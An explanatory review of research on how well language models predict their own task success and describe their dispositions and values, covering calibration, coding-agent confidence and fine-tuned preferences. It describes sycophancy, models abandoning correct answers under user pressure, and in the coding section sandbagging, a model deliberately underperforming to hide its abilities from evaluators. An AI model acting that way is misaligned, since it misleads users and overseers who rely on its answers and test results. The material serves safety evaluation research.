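# Do AI Models Know Their Own Values as Accurately as Their Own Capabilities?

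## What is being compared and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. They then usually train it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. This further training, called fine-tuning, turns a text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner. Researchers also use it to give a model a new habit.

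A trained model answers questions in ordinary language, so people can ask it whether it will solve a programming problem, drop a correct answer if a user objects, or put honesty above kindness. A self-report is a model's statement about its own capabilities, dispositions or values. Self-reports often take fewer resources to collect than tests of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long tasks with tools take a lot of resources to set up, so developers have a reason to rely on self-reports instead. How far they can do so may depend on the subject, since a model might predict well which problems it can solve but describe its own behaviour badly.

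### Capabilities, dispositions and values

A capability is what a model can do, measured by its success rate on tasks. For example, BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and the share a model solves measures its ability to write short programs.

A disposition is how a model tends to act in a kind of situation, measured as a rate of behaviour. To measure one disposition, sycophancy, Blandfort and Pawar gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and then had a simulated user insist that a different option was correct. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gave up.

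A value is what a model favours across many situations. Researchers infer it from a pattern of choices or accept the model's own statement of it. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which entity they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities, then used the answers to rank the entities. An accident of wording could explain a single choice, but it is less likely to explain why an entity ranks high after 71 comparisons.

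Capabilities and dispositions are also modelled with different equations. In item response theory, the usual statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises around b, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that dispositions, which it calls propensities, need a different curve, because too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Its model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), with a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In its example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30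 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both get a lower expected payoff than the $30 gamble offers, even if both can do the arithmetic.

When reporting on itself, a model with no information about itself except that it is strong can reasonably guess that it will pass an easy task, but it can't infer its appetite for risk from that.

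### What each answer is checked against

Capability predictions are scored against whether the model passes or fails the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would succeed at each BigCodeBench task, then had them attempt it in a separate prompt. A probability stated before the attempt is called in-advance confidence. More of the literature covers after-the-fact confidence, which a model states once it can see its own answer. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning for these tasks because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before stating its confidence.

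To check what a model says about its dispositions, researchers describe a situation, ask the model in how many cases out of 100 it would take a given action, and compare the answer with how often it does. A variant uses an implanted behaviour, a tendency that researchers train into the model so that they know the right self-description beforehand. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used randomly drawn preferences that the training examples never stated explicitly.

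Researchers usually check what a model says about its values against preferences fitted to its choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome, so that a larger gap between two utilities means a higher probability of choosing the outcome with the higher utility. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Preferences inferred from a model's choices are called revealed preferences, as distinct from the stated preferences that the model reports.

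The pass-or-fail check is the clearest of these because the standard of success doesn't depend on the model, and each attempt gives one outcome that leaves little room for interpretation. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly. Passing a mathematics benchmark is evidence of mathematical skill, but it isn't the skill itself. The check therefore applies more to predictions about particular tasks than to broad claims such as "I am good at mathematics".

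An outcome that is easy to check can still be hard for a model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar note that success on a knowledge question depends on the answer key as well as on the model's response. A model could know exactly which option it will pick and still be wrong about whether that option is correct. Whether it makes a forbidden tool call depends only on its response, so one might have expected self-reports of dispositions to be more accurate.

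How accurately a model knows its own values is hard to score because the result depends on which answers the test permits. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, once from abstract comparisons ("stated") and once from choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas ("revealed"). When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B had a correlation of about 0.2. That correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

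Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities fitted to models' choices predicted further choices of the same kind very well but did not predict effort. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, whereas texts written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of their comparisons. Questionnaires are also unreliable. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality inventory that pairs items like "I worry about things" with reversed items like "I keep my cool". A model with a real trait should answer the two differently, while a model with a habit of agreeing will tend to agree with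 both. They attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to such habits, against 9–16% in humans. The abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also notes that one model can take on personas with radically different preferences, so it is unclear whose values a questionnaire would measure.

Better methods may make these measures agree, but some models may have no single ordering of values to find. Until this is settled, a claim that a model is wrong about its values is incomplete without the measure used.

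### The scores

Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so about 90% of the answers it gives 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail. It is usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solves got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

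Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks and solves five. Beforehand, it gave a 0.9 chance of success to each task it solved and 0.8 to each task it failed. Its average prediction was 0.85 and its success rate was 0.5, so its overconfidence is 0.35. The AUROC compares each solved task with each failed one. The solved task has the higher prediction in all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Calibration is poor because the tasks at 0.9 all succeeded, an error of 0.1, and the tasks at 0.8 all failed, an error of 0.8. The average error is 0.45, which is larger than the overconfidence because the underestimate on the solved tasks cancels part of the overestimate on the failed tasks when overconfidence is calculated.

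Suppose the model instead gives 0.5 to all ten. Overconfidence is 0 and calibration is perfect, since half of the tasks rated 0.5 succeeded. But all 25 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Only the overconfident predictions would show someone which five answers to double-check. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the same point with an imaginary model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time.

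A model that is better at the task can score a higher AUROC without being any better at judging itself. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain that a model judges its answer largely from the evidence it used to produce it, and a better model has more of that evidence. For two-option tasks, they recommend dividing the skill implied by the confidence ratings by the skill shown on the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the available evidence. Cacioli, who argues that this ratio has no proper meaning for open-ended questions, instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct.

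Predictions of how often a model behaves a certain way are scored differently, by correlation and signed bias. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether predicted and actual rates rise and fall together across situations. Signed bias is the average of predicted minus actual rates, so a negative figure means the model understates the behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to pressure in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of cases in four situations and predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4%. Each prediction is one tenth of the actual rate, so the order and proportions are right and the correlation is a perfect 1, but the signed bias is −22.5 points (the average of −9, −18, −27 and −36). A developer could use these predictions to find where the model is weakest, but would badly underestimate how often it gives in there. If the model had predicted 25% everywhere, the bias would be 0, but the predictions would not rank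 the situations at all. Blandfort and Pawar score such constant predictions as a correlation of zero.

Measured rates are uncertain. If a model's true rate is 20%, a measurement on 20 questions will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Even a perfect predictor of the true rates would therefore fall short of a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling, and a low score is hard to interpret without knowing that ceiling. Raw scores for capabilities and dispositions also cannot be compared directly, because a predictor with no skill scores 0.5 on AUROC but 0 on a correlation.

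### Accuracy without self-knowledge

A model can correctly predict its own behaviour without using any knowledge specific to itself. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so a model that recognises a hard question can predict its own failure in the same way it would predict another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. Neither had a noticeable advantage in predicting itself when it saw only the question.

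Privileged access would count as self-knowledge in a stronger sense. It is information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The usual test trains a model and a second model on identical records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does. The evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage for two small models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different test and found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

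For dispositions, the shortcut is knowing how AI assistants usually behave, which a model can learn from text about them. Researchers can detect this with the generic-subject control, in which they ask the model the same question twice with the same information, once about "you" and once about "capable AI agents in general". If the generic answer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, asking about "you" did not improve accuracy, which is roughly what Blandfort and Pawar found.

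The control is informative only where models differ. The model-specific share is the fraction of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour that other models' behaviour does not explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is about 0.44. Where the share is close to zero, a model could predict nearly all the reliable variation in its own behaviour from what is typical of other models.

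### Four meanings of "lag"

The claim that AI models know their values less accurately than their capabilities can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- The reports are less accurate: they track what the model does less closely. A fair test scores both kinds of report in the same way and allows for measurement noise.
- The reports are less specific to the model. Here the comparison is with the generic-subject control and with predictions from other models. Capability reports could do poorly on this test while being quite accurate, because models tend to find the same things hard.
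- The reports are more biased. Flattery has opposite signs in the two cases, since a model flatters itself by overstating its success and by understating its harmful behaviour. The sizes are still comparable, as both are differences between a predicted and an actual rate.
- The reports are slower to improve as models get stronger. This requires a range of models on the same tests, and a constant gap would not count. The AUROC needs particular care here, because it can rise simply through a model's getting better at the tasks.

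## How well models predict their own success at tasks

### From trivia questions to new tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of self-prediction from Anthropic, defined two measures, P(True) and P(IK). Later work on the subject often starts from these measures.

P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Researchers put the question and the answer into a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next token. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the values for typical answers were close to 50% and matched actual accuracy poorly. With twenty examples, the match was reasonably good, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its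 own attempts at a question before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on short-answer tasks.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a form of confidence that a model must be trained to give before answering. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model was to answer correctly. A question the model got right 20 times out of 30 appeared in the training data 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "unknown". On trivia questions outside this training set, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

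The same predictor did less well on most other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on completing a story passage. Calibration suffered more, as the probabilities on new tasks were mostly too low, and on story completion they were low for nearly every question. Kadavath and colleagues then added arithmetic, Python and story completion to the training, which raised AUROC on all three. AUROC also rose to 0.75 on the school mathematics problems, which were still not in the training, but the predictions for them went from mostly too low to too high. The predictor's ability to rank questions seems to carry over to new tasks better than its calibration, which depends on which tasks the training included.

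P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The P(IK) training had contained only questions without added text.

Most of these models were plain text predictors. Models that Anthropic had fine-tuned into assistants looked badly calibrated, because such training pushes a model towards the answers that earn the most reward and makes its probabilities too extreme. Flattening the probabilities with a single correction removed most of the error. But the developers of many current assistants do not reveal these probabilities, so newer experiments usually ask the model to state a percentage.

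### Before and during coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their percentage chance of solving each BigCodeBench task. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", but it did not mention overconfidence. Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means their estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from the tasks they would fail.

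Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently better at judging themselves. They ordered the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Some of the Claude improvement may have little to do with self-knowledge, because overconfidence shrinks whenever a model's success rate rises while its predictions stay the same, and AUROC can rise with skill at the task. However, greater capability did not bring the same improvement in the GPT and Llama families.

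People are not especially good at predicting their own success either. Barkan and colleagues did not test humans on coding, but they cite work by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

Overconfidence may help safety researchers detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which tasks it would otherwise solve. Suppose it can solve 50 tasks out of 100 but predicts that it can solve 80, including those 50, and it aims for a score of 40. If it deliberately fails half of the 80, it will score only about 25. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice.

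In their second experiment a wrong prediction cost money. The model played a software contractor and received nine BigCodeBench tasks one after another. For each it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining changed nothing. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, which also told the model that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. To give all models the same odds, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and ran all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models that came out later.)

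Half of the contracts were therefore solvable. If a model accepts a share *s* of the solvable contracts and a share *f* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is (*s* − *f*)/2 dollars. This is zero if it accepts every contract or declines every contract, 20 cents if it accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 50 cents if it accepts all the solvable contracts and no others. A model that can partly tell the two kinds apart therefore gains nothing from that ability if it accepts every contract anyway.

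Every model remained overconfident, and after eight contracts all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half of the time. But some learned to decline contracts, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was accepting only about half of its offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, although its stated probabilities had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions and made about zero profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned a lot more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets. Most of the extra profit came from declining more contracts. Models improved little at telling good contracts from bad, with AUROC rising only slightly for many and falling for several smaller ones.

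Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. A rational contractor accepts a contract if the chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much money it has made so far. Thresholds of this kind matched nearly all of the decisions that each model made. They also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At the threshold probability *p*, a contractor with profit *w* is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

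*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value it places on each amount of profit. The scale is arbitrary, so one can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. Suppose that the threshold at zero profit is 0.7. Then 0.7 + 0.3 · *u*(−1) = 0, which makes *u*(−1) about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. Repeating the step gives the value of every other amount. For all models, more profit was worth more, as it should be, and all of them were risk-averse.

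On this analysis, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and the results were poor because the estimates were too high. This assumes that the percentage a model states is the estimate it uses to decide. Suppose a model states 80% whenever its chances are about even, and accepts a task only when it states more than 80%. It would look risk-averse here even if it were only discounting its own numbers. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much faster than its stated confidence, which could reflect either risk aversion or discounting. If it was discounting, its decisions used information about its chances that its stated confidence left out.

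The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent (a model that works step by step with tools) has to fix a reported problem in existing code. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it stated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models. For most of them, the predictions did not get better as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks that they went on to solve, while their confidence on the other tasks rose more slowly but kept rising. Most OpenAI models improved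 modestly as they worked.

This experiment could include models that reason before they act, because its tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning before the first estimate. Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning to improve the calibration of the models' confidence, but the four reasoning set-ups did about as well as the others or worse.

### Longer tasks

In that experiment, the same agent did the work and made the forecast. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used separate agents. One attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Another, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run it; partway through, with the record of the work so far; or afterwards, with the finished patch (the proposed code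 change). In one version of the final review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by AUROC.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Review of the patch | Review with bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
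| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

In the study, Gemini 3 Pro's agents succeeded 22% of the time, but its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room for ranking one task above another. Its reviewers were also overconfident, giving the finished patches a 77% chance of success on average.

For all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. The gap may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task where the patch failed, which involved a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent had estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand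 because the work required an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and estimated 82%.

Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by 0.11 on working patches and 0.12 on broken ones, so it didn't help distinguish them, and simply rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews gave much better calibration. With the other two models, it lowered the estimates more on broken patches than on working ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

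Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during the work show that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. The agent succeeded on 27% of tasks, and the estimates averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, so overconfidence gave way to underconfidence. However, the estimates fell slightly more on tasks that the agent solved than on tasks that it failed, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident instead, but the two experiments used different tasks and models, and Kaddour and colleagues got their estimates from a second agent that read the record of the work.

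A preference for their own work can't be the main reason models are overconfident. In a check on a smaller sample, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that search the web for answers to difficult questions. Five models, the largest with a trillion parameters, stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 at that point and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. At the last step, the models were still overconfident, with mean confidence at 65%, but the average AUROC was 0.85, meaning their confidence was usually higher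 on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes in the agent's approach. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for one clue, then another, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. When it combined the clues, it found Francis L. Bartels and its confidence rose to 95%. Its earlier confidence was based on searches it soon abandoned, so it had little to do with how the run ended. Li and colleagues searched for phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found such changes in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the benchmarks. Before the last change in a run, the correlation between confidence and whether the final answer was correct was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This pattern held among tasks of similar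 difficulty.

Steps after an agent's last change of direction are also closer to the answer, so this comparison alone does not prove the explanation. A test on command-line tasks supports it. Commands change files and make it hard to start again, and agents changed direction much less often in these tasks. For the three models that Li and colleagues tested, AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78.

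The 0.85 at the end is for after-the-fact confidence, because the agent has its answer by then. It is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured in ordinary reviews of finished patches. It probably helps that an agent that has found a person matching every clue has nearly checked its answer, whereas the patch reviewers read code they could not run. Li and colleagues found that agents that restarted after a run with low final confidence got more questions right than agents that stopped to rethink whenever confidence dropped during the run, and took a similar number of steps.

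Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and it is unclear whether the newer models predict their own success better or just as badly. Barkan and colleagues found that prediction improved with capability in only one model family, and Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern across their three models.

### Confidence in decisions

When a model states its chance of success as a percentage, the figure may reflect what people tend to write about similar tasks more than anything about the model. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead adapted experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is for the two to get as many right as possible. The prompt starts with a record of earlier questions, from which the model can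 learn how good the teammate is. Ackerman had tested each model separately on the same questions to see whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

Models may delegate a question only because it looks hard. To account for this, Ackerman measured the correlation between delegating and earlier errors after controlling for question length, topic, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

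A low value can mean that the model has a poor internal signal of its confidence or that it uses a good one poorly. Some developers let users see the probability a model gives each answer option, and an even spread suggests uncertainty. For these models, Ackerman compared delegation with the spread in the earlier test and found a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models thus acted on their own uncertainty to some extent. But that uncertainty was an unreliable guide to mistakes, because the AUROC of the answer probabilities ranged only from 0.5 to 0.75.

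Surface cues often influenced delegation at least as much as the model's own record did, and some were misleading. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although they did better than average on those. Habit also affected delegation. OpenAI's models usually answered too many questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 was ever part of a team that scored higher than its better member did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

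An early report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, shows how such habits can hide a model's ability to predict its own success. Eight of 11 models scored higher on multiple-choice science questions when they could delegate than when they answered alone, but only two did on short factual questions. GPT-4o failed to improve on the factual questions because it delegated too rarely, Claude 3 Haiku because it delegated too often, and DeepSeek's model because it gave wrong answers during the game to questions it had previously got right. When the analysis compared each decision to answer or delegate with whether the model had earlier got that question right, most models did better than chance on both kinds of question.

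Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, is closer to a prediction of behaviour. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To do well, the model has to work out what it would have answered. In the baseline, Ackerman tells the model only that its answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often than in the baseline, but at best about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that Ackerman could not explain by simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly. Success in one game was not closely correlated with success in the other. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own answer is a separate skill from judging whether one knows the answer, and a rarer one. This suggests that a model can predict its capabilities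 well without predicting its behaviour well.

### Training on actual outcomes

Warnings and past failures in the prompt did not remove overconfidence, so training is an obvious thing to try. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step of a task how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The tasks included finding and moving objects in simulated households that the agent explores through text, text adventure games and online shopping. Part of the reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

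1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. With a true chance of 20%, for example, a model that states 20% earns 0.84 on average and one that states 90% earns 0.35. Exaggeration in either direction costs reward.

After Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts, the AUROC of its confidence rose from between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to guessing, to 0.68 for the household tasks, 0.72 for the text games and 0.85 for shopping. Much of this gain might come from tracking how long the attempt has gone on, since longer attempts are more likely to fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on the household tasks and text games. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the trained model's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained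 model's were near 0.5. Training had therefore added some information that step number and output length do not contain.

Hathidara also trained agents while they acted in the household simulation. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed success, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the details of the reward. The share of tasks solved stayed at about 20%. The drop in calibration error is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent could have achieved almost no error by always stating 5.7%. That was the share of all steps that belonged to successful attempts, which is low because failed attempts take more steps. The trained agents had moved a long way towards always stating a low number, with mean confidence falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Better evidence of learning is that AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69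 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

To find out what the agents had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable improvement. The agents had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, and were no better at noticing that a particular attempt was going wrong. In the text games, training did help them distinguish between attempts at the same task, but only in the early steps. It is unclear whether larger models would learn more from this training. The largest model Hathidara tried had 14 billion parameters, and its results were in the same direction but came from fewer test tasks.

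### Predictions by other models

The percentages in the coding experiments may be accurate because the models can tell which tasks are hard for most models, which an outsider could also do. Xiao and colleagues provide only weak evidence for this. Their trained predictors had no noticeable advantage in judging themselves from the question alone. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B was right about its own correctness 77.6% of the time, and the corresponding figure for Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2%. But Llama-3-70B answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate.

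In the same work, Qwen2.5-72B judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did when both could see the answers. Qwen2.5-72B is the stronger model on MMLU and was more likely to know the right answer itself. Xiao and colleagues also found that training on other models' successes and failures helped a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, predict whether its own answers were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 after training on the records of eight models together, against 0.84 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record.

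The outside model predicted whether Llama-3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own P(True). The comparison favours the outside model because it was trained on Llama's past results and Llama was not, but it does show how much such a record helps prediction. Knowing which model wrote an answer helped less. In a version given only the question, the chosen option and the model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

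Calibration on new material was as much of a problem as in 2022. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the one trained on trivia. A correction fitted to 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. If a model still ranks answers well on a new kind of task, a developer can therefore correct its confidence levels with a modest number of checked results.

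An advantage from self-knowledge would be easy to miss in such averages, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. It should show most clearly on questions that only one of two models can answer, and Kadavath and colleagues had tested this with trivia. They took two models with the same design and roughly equal ability but different training text, and trained each to predict its own success from its record of right and wrong answers. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions that only it got right. On the 650 that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%.

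The researchers also swapped the records, since each model had learned from a different one. A predictor that started from B predicted B's results better than one that started from A, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85. For A's results, the starting model made no difference. This is some evidence that a model has information about itself, but that information adds little to what a similar model can learn from the same record. A developer deciding which tasks to give a model could get most of the benefit of self-prediction by keeping a record of the model's results and training a different model on that record.

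## How well models describe behaviour that training put into them

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it about a behaviour they trained into it, since they already know the right description. They fine-tune the model on examples that show a tendency without stating it, such as a long series of choices that favour risky bets. Then, in a new conversation, they ask the model how it behaves. The model can't infer the answer from its earlier choices, which aren't in the conversation, or repeat a description from the fine-tuning examples, which didn't include one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

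### Five hundred random preferences

A model that only has to choose between "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test using 100 invented agents, each of which made only one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, and the agent chose the option with the higher weighted total.

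Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, and condo B scores 0.5 and 0.1. A's total is 72 − 20 = 52 and B's is 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses A.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers calculated the weights that best explained those choices (the "used weights"). These had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the agents' random weights, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making the agent's decision and to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They averaged ten reports per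 agent. The table gives the correlation between reported and used weights.

| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted, reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
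| Native, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

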